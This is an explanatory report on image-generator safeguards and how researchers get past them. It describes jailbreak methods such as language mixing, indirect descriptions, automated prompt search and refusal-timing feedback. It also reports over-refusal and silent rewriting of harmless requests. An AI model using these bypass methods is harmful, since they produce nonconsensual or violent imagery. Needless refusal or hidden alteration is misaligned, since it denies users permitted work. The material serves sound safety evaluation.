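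Villa and colleagues have some evidence that two filters can treat the same rewritten prompt differently. They took revised prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted and sent the 100 with the highest harm scores to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23. Rewriting had therefore left wording in some prompts that another OpenAI filter would not allow. The researchers did not report how DALL·E 2 handled the original versions, so the test doesn't show how many of the other 77 became acceptable through rewriting.

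### "Without" and "no"

An image model asked for a living room without a television may well include one. Li and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, describe CLIP's text encoder as treating a prompt much like a loose collection of words, with little sensitivity to negation. One likely reason is that captions mostly describe what a picture contains, so training includes few captions that mention what is absent.

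When a prompt uses negation, a more capable filter can be worse at predicting the picture. A language model that handles negation correctly may approve a prompt because it excludes something prohibited, while the image model draws it anyway. A simple blocklist would stop the prompt because it contains the prohibited word. Although the user asked for the thing to be left out, the block may be justified because the image model might have drawn it.

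Villa and colleagues identified this gap between the language model and the image model's text encoder as a weakness of DALL·E 3's design. They inferred from outside the system that it uses a CLIP encoder. Systems with other encoders could handle negation better.

A good rewriter removes the mismatch by describing only what should appear. For a living room without a television, it could write "a living room with a sofa, a bookshelf and a bare wall." Copying "without a television" into the new prompt would leave the mismatch in place. A rewriter can also create a new mismatch by adding exclusions to make a prompt safer. For example, "with no visible injuries" introduces injuries into a prompt that may not have mentioned them.

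VALOR avoids the problem in another way. It turns a prohibition into a picture of a prohibition sign, which gives the image model something to draw.

### Languages with little training text

Language models and text filters learn mostly from the languages that dominate the web. In the web collection that Villa and colleagues used to classify languages, English accounted for 45.5% of pages, or about 1.27 billion, while the rarest language in their sample had 14,241 pages. Developers also do most safety training in English, and the researchers note that its effects don't carry over well to other languages without extra work.

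A filter may miss a prompt that uses a word it hasn't learned, but the image model may not have learned the word either. In that case, the filter passes the prompt and the image model draws something unrelated. The danger arises when the image model has learned more of the language than the filter has. Millière's hybrid words worked partly because the training captions were in several languages, which the developers may not have planned.

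A rewriting model can create this mismatch by translating. ChatGPT reportedly translated every request into English, so DALL·E 3's image model could draw requests it might not otherwise have handled. If the language model translated a language well but refused harmful requests in it less reliably, it would translate some of those requests and pass them to the image model.

Translating the prompt into English also helps filters, which probably work best in English, but only if they check the revised prompt.

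### How often current checks disagree

Native image generation may narrow the gap between how a rewriter and a separate text encoder interpret a prompt. But the provider's filters are still separate models, and they can classify the prompt and the picture differently. This still happens in current systems when, for example, the meaning of lettering requested in the prompt affects the rest of the scene.

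OpenAI's test of the prompt check and the image check in ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives an idea of how common disagreement is. The counts for each combination follow from the company's totals:

| Prohibited pictures caught by | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 469 (68%) | 173 (37%) |
| Only the image check | 129 (19%) | 184 (40%) |
| Only the prompt check | 60 (9%) | 49 (11%) |
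| Neither | 27 (4%) | 58 (13%) |

The two checks disagreed on 28% of the prohibited pictures in instant mode and 50% in thinking mode. Not every disagreement means the filter and the generator read the prompt differently, since either check can make a mistake. The table leaves out the opposite case, in which the prompt check would have blocked a prompt that led to a harmless picture.

Thinking mode makes many adversarial requests safe. Prohibited images on which the checks disagreed made up 6.1% of all images generated in instant mode and 3.4% in thinking mode. The prompt check's detection rate was lower in thinking mode, which may mean that mostly difficult requests remained. But thinking mode also adds details through reasoning and web search, so some of the prohibited content may never have been in the user's prompt. OpenAI's figures don't distinguish between these two explanations.

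## Tests of deployed services and the countermeasures proposed

Outside researchers have tested commercial image services too. Unlike OpenAI, they can't see which layer caught a request or how often the safeguards refuse ordinary users. But they can keep changing their prompts until one works, as a determined user would, whereas a company's test prompts are fixed.

### White Circle's automated search

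*RISE*, a program from the security company White Circle, searches for ways to make image services produce nude pictures of women, which the services prohibit. According to *RISE* (2026), the program first sent 2,500 requests to each service to find approaches that worked. It then kept the five best and sent another 1,500. White Circle has not released the prompts or the approaches.

The program sent each prompt three times, and the prompt counted as a success if any of the three pictures broke the nudity rules. A vision-language model scored the pictures, and people then checked the scores.

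| Service | Confirmed by people, first stage | Flagged by the model, second stage | Confirmed by people, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |

The news coverage used the figures in the last column, which are shares of prompts, not of pictures. If just one in three pictures from each successful prompt was prohibited, 4.4% of the DALL·E 3 pictures broke the rules.

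These rates measure how well each service withstands a persistent automated attack, and they don't apply to ordinary users. Every prompt was an attempt to break the rules, and the second stage used only approaches that had already worked well. Even among people who want prohibited pictures, most don't have a program that can send thousands of requests.

White Circle later tested two newer models and got worse results. EURweb reports rates of 20.7% for Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, both more than double those of their predecessors. If people did not confirm the new results, some of the increase could come from mistakes by the judging model, but the new rates are also higher than the older models' unconfirmed rates of 15.8% and 5.1%. Chance may also have affected the results, since a second search of the same service could find better or worse approaches.

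OpenAI's own comparison found no significant difference between Images 2.0 and Flare, but it used a fixed set of prompts.

Nobody has established why the newer models did worse. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports White Circle's two guesses: more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the developers may have put capability ahead of protection. OpenAI and Google did not initially respond to Ars Technica's questions about the results.

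White Circle also tested four other kinds of harm. People checked only samples of most of these pictures, so the company multiplied the flagged rate by the share of flagged pictures that people confirmed. For hateful pictures from DALL·E 3, that gives 69.9% × 0.47 = 32.9%.

| Kind of harm | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
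| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

GPT-Image-2 resisted requests for nudity much better than any of these. The comparison with DALL·E 3 is less reliable, because White Circle used a different language model to write DALL·E 3's prompts for self-harm and violence. The labellers also agreed less often about those two harms than about nudity.

### Older attacks under a stricter judge

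White Circle's rates look low compared with the 30–50% that some earlier research reported for well-protected services. The company attributes much of the difference to how researchers judged success. RPG-RT, a 2025 method, appeared to succeed on 17 of 33 prompts when scored with the nudity detector NudeNet. When White Circle scored the same run with its own judge, only 3 of 990 attempts had produced a prohibited image.

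SneakyPrompt, the search program that succeeded 57% of the time on DALL·E 2, had no confirmed successes on DALL·E 3. Prompt rewriting may have made such searches harder, but DALL·E 3 also had other new safeguards. White Circle was presenting a competing method and describes its reproductions of older methods as best effort, so the original developers might have had more success.

### Many filters under one protocol

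Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench* (2025), compared filters on shared collections of prompts and pictures that people had labelled. The harmful examples covered a wide range, from nudity to disinformation and copyright infringement. These are some of the results:

| Filter | What it examines | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Prompt | 15.6% | 1.6% |
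| Azure Text Moderation | Prompt | 32.4% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompt | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| Google Text Moderation | Prompt | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | Prompt | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, with examples | Prompt | 86.7% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Picture | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Azure Image Moderation | Picture | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| LlavaGuard | Picture | 44.9% | 4.1% |
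| Multihead Detector | Picture | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | Picture | 86.4% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o blocked more than half of the harmless requests when it filtered prompts, but only 2.9% of harmless pictures when it filtered images, where it still caught almost as much harm. The two test sets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that seeing the picture makes GPT-4o a much better filter.

OpenAI's Moderation service ranked prompts by harm better than the other prompt filters, with an AUC of 0.93, but at its default threshold it caught fewer than half of the harmful ones. An operator could catch more by lowering the threshold, but that wouldn't help with images, where the service's AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

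Jin and colleagues also relabelled I2P, the collection of prompts that many studies in earlier sections used. People judged 36.3% of its prompts to be safe or irrelevant. Commercial classifiers may have done so badly on I2P in Yang and colleagues' test of GuardT2I partly because some of the prompts they "missed" were harmless.

The researchers then combined a prompt check by GPT-4o-mini with an image check by the Multihead Detector and tested the combination against five published attacks on seven openly available image models. Two of the attacks got 50–59% of their prompts past both checks. But human reviewers confirmed a harmful image for only about 1–8% of those two attacks' prompts, because many of the disguised prompts no longer produced anything prohibited. A high bypass rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much harmful content gets through.

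### Political pictures in disguise

Visible nudity is easier to detect than harm that depends on an image's political or legal meaning. *A Safety Report* (2026) found that Google's Nano Banana Pro reliably suppressed nudity but often missed copyright infringement and prohibited political content. Overall, the model complied in 65.6% of the report's regulatory tests.

A study reported in January 2026 tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, all using OpenAI's gpt-image-1, would generate political images. According to Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*, the researchers wrote 240 prompts involving 36 public figures, requesting images such as an elected leader holding an extremist symbol. The systems blocked every prompt submitted in plain English.

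The researchers then disguised the same scenes with indirect descriptions and a mixture of languages. The attack succeeded in up to 86% of cases on one system and in 68% and 76% on the other two. All three used the same image generator, so the differences probably come from the language models or the filters around them.

The choice of languages affected how often attempts succeeded. When the researchers mixed languages at random, fewer than 32% of attempts succeeded on any system. This suggests that the filters detected political content better in some languages than in others, as Villa and colleagues had argued for DALL·E 3.

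The perfect result in English would have been misleading by itself, because it showed only that the safeguards detected these scenes when the prompt described them directly, not that they could detect them in the finished images. If the image check had detected them as reliably, disguising the prompt would have made little difference.

### Mindgard and the harmless-looking instruction

In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had slightly altered a widely shared prompt for getting funny pictures from ChatGPT. The altered prompt produced gory and sexualised pictures even though it didn't specify a subject, according to MyJoyOnline's reprint of the article, *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. The BBC saw some of the pictures, including one of a dead young woman covered in blood, but did not publish the prompt.

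The instruction contained nothing for an input filter to detect, so only the image check could catch the pictures, and it missed at least some of them. Mindgard's finding doesn't include a success rate, so it shows that the failure was possible, but not how common it was.

Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but found the block easy to get around. After the BBC contacted the company, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers replied that further small changes still produced troubling pictures.

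OpenAI doesn't claim in its statement that the new safeguards stop every variation, so both accounts could be true. The claim that the fix failed comes from Mindgard, whose business is finding such faults. Still, such a failure would be expected if OpenAI had blocked certain wordings without improving the image check.

A similar dispute had arisen a few months earlier. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way to make sexualised pictures of real and fictitious people. Mindgard says it discovered the method on 1 January, reported it to OpenAI on 28 January and published it on 19 February. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard showed the BBC a new picture that it said it had made using a different method.

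### Grok and the choice of rules

Around the start of 2026, many users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. They didn't need to disguise their requests, and Grok posted the results publicly.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives figures from before and after xAI tightened its safeguards. In a sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, about half showed people in minimal attire, most of them women. By 13–14 January, the share had fallen below 10%. Fewer such requests may explain some of the fall, but a drop that large within two weeks suggests that xAI could have prevented many of the pictures earlier.

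After authorities threatened penalties, xAI said it had introduced measures against edits that put real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis, according to JCNET's *Além de Grok, ChatGPT também tira roupa de pessoas sem permissão* (2026). But the measures did not cover all of xAI's products equally, and AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app could still produce much more explicit pictures, including full nudity.

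Better detection won't block pictures that the provider's rules allow, and providers sometimes loosen those rules. JCNET's reporter found that ChatGPT would also replace people's clothes with swimwear, using pictures of himself and of invented characters. OpenAI told JCNET that it had recently loosened safeguards that were too strict, such as blocks on images of breastfeeding and of adults in swimwear in non-sexual settings.

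Those changes restored legitimate uses, but they also made it harder to stop someone from editing a photograph of a person who hadn't agreed.

### Translating prompts and tightening checks

The political study tested two defences. In the first, the system translated each prompt into the language most closely tied to its political subject. This cut the attack's success rate to about 14–18%. Translation undoes the mixing of languages, but it doesn't make indirect descriptions explicit.

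Translation requires extra computing unless the service already rewrites prompts, and translation errors can change what the user asked for. Help Net Security gives no false positive rate for this defence, so it's unclear how many harmless requests it would block.

The second defence, a strict instruction to the language model, stopped every attack but also blocked ordinary political requests. In some cases the system rejected every harmless prompt in the test. Such a service would be useless to a newspaper that wanted an illustration of an election debate.

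White Circle tested a stricter output classifier on its own system, built on the openly available image model FLUX.2. With a threshold of 0.85, two older automated attacks produced prohibited pictures in 8.3% and 13.0% of attempts. When the company lowered the threshold to 0.05 without retraining the attacks, neither succeeded. A threshold that low would probably also block many harmless pictures, which the test did not measure.

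### Sharing filters across products

When a company has weaker safeguards on one product than another, users can switch to the weaker one. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and a service called Recraft refused to make identity documents for minors in their consumer apps but made them through their developer APIs. AI or Not sells software that detects AI-generated content and announced the finding in a press release, but the gap it describes resembles the one between Grok on X and Grok's own app.

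Sharing filters would help a system block prompts that it accepts but another rejects. Villa and colleagues' comparison of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 gives a rough idea of the effect. DALL·E 3 rejected 29 of the 84 prompts, and a system with both sets of filters would have rejected 37. The researchers did not run this combined system or measure how many harmless requests it would block.

A prompt that gets past a shared filter may work on every product that uses that filter. Developers with a legitimate need for looser rules, such as makers of medical software, would also have to accept the consumer standard or ask for an exception.

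The same filters can also be more effective with one image model than with another. OpenAI built the safeguards for Images 2.5 on the same foundations as those for Images 2.0, with some additions, yet White Circle's success rate more than doubled from GPT-Image-2 to GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. The filters may have been equally strict while the newer model drew prohibited scenes more readily.

### Remembering refusals and revealing less

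A service can store, or *cache*, each request it rejects and reject it again if a user resubmits it. This stops users from repeating a prompt until a random decision lets it through. A cache lookup is fast, but the service has to keep users' rejected requests, which may be private. Users whose harmless requests were refused by chance would also gain nothing by trying again.

White Circle's program sent each prompt three times, so in an average run at least a third of its successes should have come from the first attempt, which a cache could not have blocked. Even a perfect cache could therefore have reduced DALL·E 3's rate only from 13.3% to about 4.4%. The reduction would have been smaller if many first attempts produced an acceptable picture, because the cache would have had no refusal to store. A cache that matches only identical text also fails as soon as the user changes a word.

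Providers can also disclose less about refusals. Villa and colleagues inferred the order of DALL·E's filters partly from how long each rejection took, and they warn that an automated attack could use the same information as feedback. If every refusal took the same time and showed the same message, an attacker would find it harder to tell whether the prompt or the generated image had caused the refusal.

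But to hide the difference completely, the service would have to delay quick refusals until a picture would normally be finished. Honest users would wait longer, and developers would lose the error details that help them fix harmless prompts. Hiding this information would slow an attacker's search but not end it, since the attacker would still see whether a picture arrives and what it shows.

### Watching for repeated attempts

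Automated attacks such as SneakyPrompt and White Circle's program need many requests. A provider could compare each new request with the same user's recent ones and step in when they send many small variations of a refused prompt.

A detector could compare prompts using the cosine similarity between their embeddings. *RISE* reports that RPG-RT's prompts had an average similarity of 0.81 to others from the same starting point, while two measurements of White Circle's own prompts gave 0.64 and 0.54. A detector tuned to near-identical prompts would therefore be more likely to notice RPG-RT. White Circle did not test such a detector, but its figures suggest that newer attacks would be harder to catch this way.

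Honest users also submit variations of the same prompt. A designer may send twenty versions to get the lighting right, and someone who gets an unjustified refusal is likely to rephrase the request. The detector would make fewer mistakes if it counted only variations that followed a refusal and took into account how serious the refused content was.

Account enforcement uses this history to warn, limit or suspend a user. OpenAI told JCNET that users can lose their accounts for repeated violations. This could work against a program like White Circle's, which had to send thousands of requests that mostly failed. It would be much less effective against Mindgard's prompt, which looked harmless and needed few attempts.

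A mistaken suspension is worse for the user than a mistaken refusal. If a service wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, a designer who makes 2,000 such requests will be blocked about 20 times. A rule that suspended users after 20 blocks would remove some of the service's most active customers. Human review can prevent many of these mistakes, but reviewers cost money and have to look at users' private requests.

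White Circle's and Mindgard's results don't show how many attackers a provider would catch this way. Suspended users can open new accounts, and attackers can spread requests across several accounts from the start. Attackers can also switch to an openly available model on their own computers.

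## Following the user's intent while blocking harm

An image generator with safeguards can mishandle a request in three ways. It can refuse something the provider's rules allow (over-refusal), silently change the request so that the user gets a picture of something else, or carry out a harmful request. Users notice a refusal at once but may never notice a silent change, and the people hurt by a harmful picture are often not the ones who requested it.

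### One request, four responses

A user might ask for a nude female torso for a medical illustration. The user could be a nurse making a leaflet on breast examination, or someone who mentions medicine only as a cover for a sexual picture. Refusing the nurse would be over-refusal if the provider allows non-sexual nudity in medical pictures. It would not have been over-refusal under the rules in OpenAI's 2023 system card, which counted nudity in a medical context among the early DALL·E 3 images that broke its content policy.

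The system could refuse the request or, without telling the user, rewrite it to ask for a labelled line drawing. It could also ask what the picture is for and draw it if the answer is convincing, or draw it straight away and use an output classifier to decide whether to show it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people send this request, of whom 900 want a medical picture and 100 want a sexual one. The line drawing is no use to 180 of the 900. A question makes 90 of the 900 give up, and 30 of the 100 who want a sexual picture answer it convincingly. The classifier misses 10% of the sexual pictures and blocks 10% of the medical ones.

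| Response | Honest users without a picture | Honest users with the wrong picture | Harmful pictures delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite silently | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| Ask, then draw | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| Draw, then check | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask, draw and check | 171 | 0 | 3 |

No response is best on every measure, so the choice depends on how bad each error is. Suppose a harmful picture counts ten times as much as a refusal, and a wrong picture counts twice as much as a refusal because the nurse may print it without noticing. Drawing and then checking has the lowest total, at 90 + 10 × 10 = 190, compared with 360 for silent rewriting. If a harmful picture counts a hundred times as much as a refusal, silent rewriting has the lower total, at 360 compared with 1,090.

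The question in this example is about the user's purpose, which the system can't verify. If the system asked about the picture instead, such as whether a line drawing would do, it wouldn't have to rely on the user's honesty. It would offer the same milder picture as the silent rewrite, but the nurse could object before the system draws it.

### Details that nobody requested

When ChatGPT expanded prompts for early versions of DALL·E 3, it sometimes changed details the user had given, added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. OpenAI called this *over-grounding*. The company also warned that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, carry biases of its own and go against a user's preferences.

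It is hard for a rewriter to infer why a prompt leaves out a detail. A prompt for a portrait of a veterinarian leaves the person's appearance open, and any reasonable choice will do, but a prompt for a street at dawn may mention no people because the user wants an empty street.

OpenAI had apparently tried a simpler method with DALL·E 2. Salvaggio (2023) reports in *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"* that Thao Phan and Fabian Offert found evidence in 2022 that the system inserted words such as "black" or "woman" into prompts like "doctor", which would otherwise have produced mostly white men in lab coats. When some users asked for a person holding a sign but didn't specify its text, the sign sometimes showed one of the inserted words. Salvaggio writes that the DALL·E 3 system card confirms the approach, but the card describes the newer model's rewriting, so it is only indirect evidence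 about DALL·E 2.

Adding a demographic term, such as an ethnicity, to a prompt for a doctor does no harm, because a doctor could be anyone. It can produce the wrong image when the prompt implies who the people are without describing them. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew people of several ethnic backgrounds in response to a request for German soldiers in 1943. The prompt didn't mention ethnicity, but the date and the army largely determined it. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on the problem.

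Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests that clearly shouldn't show a range. It also said the model had become much more cautious than intended and was refusing harmless prompts. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Gemini rejected requests for pictures of white people while accepting similar requests for other groups. Gemini was therefore making two of the three errors at once, and they needed separate fixes.

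Image models still refuse some requests on such subjects. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including 44.0% of those about race. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. Some of the refused prompts were neutral, such as one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. Others may have deserved a refusal, so 21.2% is not an over-refusal rate. The refusals also make it hard to compare bias in Google's model with bias in others, because its score covers only the prompts for which it returned an image.

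### How rewriting adds stereotypes

OpenAI introduced rewriting partly to reduce stereotypes, but a rewriter can also add them. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected revised prompts from DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. They set each of 280 everyday scenes, such as a living room, in 31 combinations of place and language. For example, they submitted "a living room in Italy" in Italian.

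For each place, the researchers identified the ten most distinctive added words, then counted how many revised prompts contained at least one of them. For Switzerland and the Nordic places that scored highest on their overall measure of narrowness, 77–96% of revised prompts did. The rewriters added words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" almost regardless of the subject. They added winter scenery to prompts about Finland even when the subject was advertising or politics, and they added pyramids and hieroglyphs to prompts about Egypt.

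Urman and colleagues also measured how far naming a place moved the revised prompt away from the one for the same scene with no place named:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity of the two revised prompts' embeddings

The average distance was smallest for the United States, at 0.21–0.31 depending on the system, and reached 0.47 for Finland. The researchers conclude that the rewriters treat American scenes as closest to the default. However, the American prompts and those with no place named were in English, while the Finnish prompts were in Finnish, so some of the difference may come from the language.

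To test whether the added words affected the pictures, the team gave original and revised prompts to two openly available image models that had no rewriter. The test covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only with the revised prompts, as did pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom. India was a partial exception because the image models already produced some cultural markers from the original prompts, though the rewriter added different ones, such as marigolds.

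This is good evidence that rewriting can cause stereotyped pictures, because the image model was the same in both conditions. It doesn't show that users disliked the pictures. Someone who asks for a living room in Finland may welcome snow outside the window, but probably not in every picture of Finland.

### Rewriting for people who know what they want

Microsoft says DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting improves pictures "while maintaining intent". *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment that tested how well people could get the picture they wanted with and without this rewriting.

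Each participant saw one of 15 target pictures and had 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as possible, using at least ten prompts. The researchers paid $4 for taking part and another $8 to the top fifth. They randomly assigned participants to one of three systems without telling them which:

- DALL·E 2
- DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged
- DALL·E 3 with its normal rewriting by GPT-4, which participants couldn't see

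After exclusions, 1,893 people remained. The researchers generated ten pictures from each prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, measured as the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings.

| Comparison with DALL·E 2 | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 with rewriting suppressed | 0.0164 |
| DALL·E 3 with normal rewriting | 0.0069 |

GPT-4's rewriting of prompts removed 58% of the newer model's benefit (95% confidence interval: 40–76%). GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning of the instructions. The full benefit was modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations, so many participants with the older model still did better than many with the newer one.

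The researchers also ran the prompts written for DALL·E 2 through DALL·E 3 with rewriting suppressed. This raised similarity by 0.0084, about half of the full gain. The other half came from how people wrote prompts for DALL·E 3. Their prompts were 24% longer, and they were more likely to refine an earlier prompt than to start again.

With normal rewriting, people's gain (0.0069) was slightly smaller than the gain from running prompts written for the old model on the newer one (0.0084). The difference is small enough to be chance, but the benefit of adapting prompts seems to have disappeared. Hidden rewriting may have made learning harder, because a user who changes one word and gets a very different picture can't tell whether that word or something GPT-4 added caused the change.

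The task was a hard test for a rewriter designed to add detail, because participants had an exact picture in mind and almost anything GPT-4 invented would be wrong. Someone who types "a cat" and hopes for a pleasant surprise might prefer the rewritten version, but this experiment didn't measure that. However, the hidden instruction didn't suppress all rewriting, so the experiment may understate the effect of rewriting on exact work.

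### Harmless requests that look harmful

*OVERT* is a benchmark of 4,600 harmless prompts that resemble prohibited ones, in nine categories such as violence, privacy and copyright. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to write most of the prompts from harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse. The same model then filtered out harmful prompts. People checked samples of the remaining prompts and judged more than 92% in each category to be harmless.

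The team also made a harmful counterpart for most of the prompts in a smaller set of 1,800 and tested both kinds on five systems. In the table, a system handles a harmful prompt safely if it refuses or if its picture is harmless, according to a majority of three vision-language models.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
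| DALL·E 3, developer API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Safer systems tended to refuse more harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between the two measures, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They plotted each of the five systems once for each of four broad kinds of harm. If the correlation comes from those 20 points, some of it may reflect subjects that make every system cautious. Ranking the five systems by their averages in the table gives a correlation of 0.7.

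The trade-off varies between systems, however. DALL·E 3's developer API refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro while handling more of the harmful ones safely. When the same image model was used in ChatGPT, the share of harmful prompts handled safely was 15 percentage points higher, but the refusal rate for harmless prompts was 33 points higher.

A system can refuse many prompts and still be poor at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. Among prompts about illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless ones but only 67% of the harmful ones. For example, it refused a prompt for a video game scene about planning drug-smuggling routes, but not the matching prompt for a realistic scene of smugglers planning them.

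Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than in these tests, because the team kept only prompts that another model often refused. The team also used its own standard to decide which prompts were harmless. It treated educational use of copyrighted material as acceptable, but a provider may prohibit that use, in which case a refusal follows the provider's rules. The tests predate native image generation in ChatGPT, so the figures show how safety and over-refusal can vary together but not how today's systems rank.

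Whether a prompt is blocked can also depend on the country it mentions. When Urman and colleagues collected their revised prompts, DALL·E 3 blocked political scenes set in places such as China and Russia much more often than equivalent scenes in Western countries. GPT-Image-1.5 also blocked political prompts unevenly, while Imagen 4 generated images for all 8,960 prompts.

A refusal can even affect later requests in the same chat. *The Violation State* (2026) reports a test of a multimodal chat system in which some conversations already contained a content violation, apparently involving copyright in property photographs. In those conversations, the system refused 116 of 120 unrelated image requests, including every request for a coffee cup. It refused none of 40 in fresh conversations. It still wrote computer code in both, so only image generation was affected. The test covered one system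 and four image prompts, but it shows how a clarification after a refusal could fail. Even if the nurse explains the leaflet clearly, the system might keep refusing until she opens a new chat.

### Replacing refusals with rewrites

Cheng and colleagues also tried to reduce over-refusal by having a language model rewrite the harmless prompts to avoid whatever triggered the refusal while keeping the meaning. People then judged whether the meaning had stayed the same.

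| Subject | Rewrites that kept the meaning | Refused by ChatGPT | Refused by Imagen 3 | Refused by FLUX1.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 66.2% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 68.0% → 50.5% | 62.0% → 41.9% |
| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 48.0% → 2.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

Rewriting nearly eliminated ChatGPT's refusals, but it changed the meaning of many of the accepted prompts. For sexual content, ChatGPT accepted 63.5% of the original prompts and 93% of the rewritten ones. However, only 59–66% of the rewritten prompts were both accepted and faithful to the original, depending on how many of the refused prompts had also changed in meaning. Rewriting therefore mostly replaced refusals with images that didn't match the request, and hardly any more users would have received what they asked for.

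Rewriting helped more with prompts about illegal activities, raising the share that were accepted and faithful from 26% to between 41% and 44%. However, more than half of all the prompts would have produced a picture based on a changed meaning.

Adding a safe context to a prompt, such as an educational purpose, usually preserved its meaning, but replacing a sensitive word with a vague one often didn't. For the medical illustration, "an anatomical diagram for a health leaflet" would keep the nurse's purpose, while "a woman at a clinic" would lose it. Adding context may also help a harmful request past a text filter, because the rewriter may supply an innocent purpose that the user never had.

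### Editing a picture that is already harmful

Editing makes the user's intent harder to judge, because the risk can lie in the uploaded picture, the instruction or both. For example, blurring part of a violent photograph would make it milder, but sharpening the same part might not.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested this with 660 pictures, half of them harmful, and nine general instructions. Some instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, and others would reduce harm, such as blurring sensitive details. The rest asked for harmful changes. These are the shares of requests that two systems refused:

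| Picture | Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | gpt-image-1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Harmless | Reduces harm | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Harmless | Harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Harmful | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Harmful | Reduces harm | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Harmful | Harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% |

Both systems refused about a fifth of the requests to make a harmful picture milder, nearly as often as they refused neutral edits to the same pictures. A moderator or teacher trying to obscure something disturbing in a picture could therefore get the same refusal as someone polishing the picture for publication.

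Neutral edits to harmful pictures are a less clear case. Yang and colleagues count a refusal as a success, because improving the picture could help it spread, but they acknowledge that others may disagree. For example, a journalist might have good reason to brighten a war photograph.

Refusals on harmless pictures partly reflected the subject. On harmless pictures in the benchmark, which came from risky categories such as violence, Gemini refused an average of 10.9% of the neutral and harm-reducing edits, and OpenAI's model refused 7.0%. On 200 ordinary photographs from another collection, the rates fell to 3.6% and 0.7%. (The paper compares these with 14.0% and 11.5%, but those figures also include harm-reducing edits to harmful pictures.)

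The systems' behaviour also differed from the written rules, so a user who reads the rules can't reliably predict a refusal. According to the researchers, OpenAI explicitly prohibits political content, while Google's rules don't address it. Yet OpenAI's model allowed 70.4% of the edits to harmful political pictures, and Google's allowed only 34.8%.

The study recorded only whether a system returned a picture, so an accepted request may have produced something harmless. Both models were also cheaper or older than their makers' best. Still, the results show that the two systems gave much more weight to the instruction than to the input picture, except with sexual images, which they recognised more reliably.

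### OpenAI's case for narrower rules

When OpenAI introduced 4o image generation in March 2025, Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, said the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to more precise rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. She argued that employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what everyone else may create. People who write rules can also easily imagine the worst possible picture, but they rarely notice the useful ones that a refusal prevents.

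Refusals can be offensive in themselves. Jang gave the example of earlier systems refusing to make a person in a picture heavier, which implied something was wrong with being heavy. She also argued that a complete ban on hate symbols would prevent educational and cultural uses.

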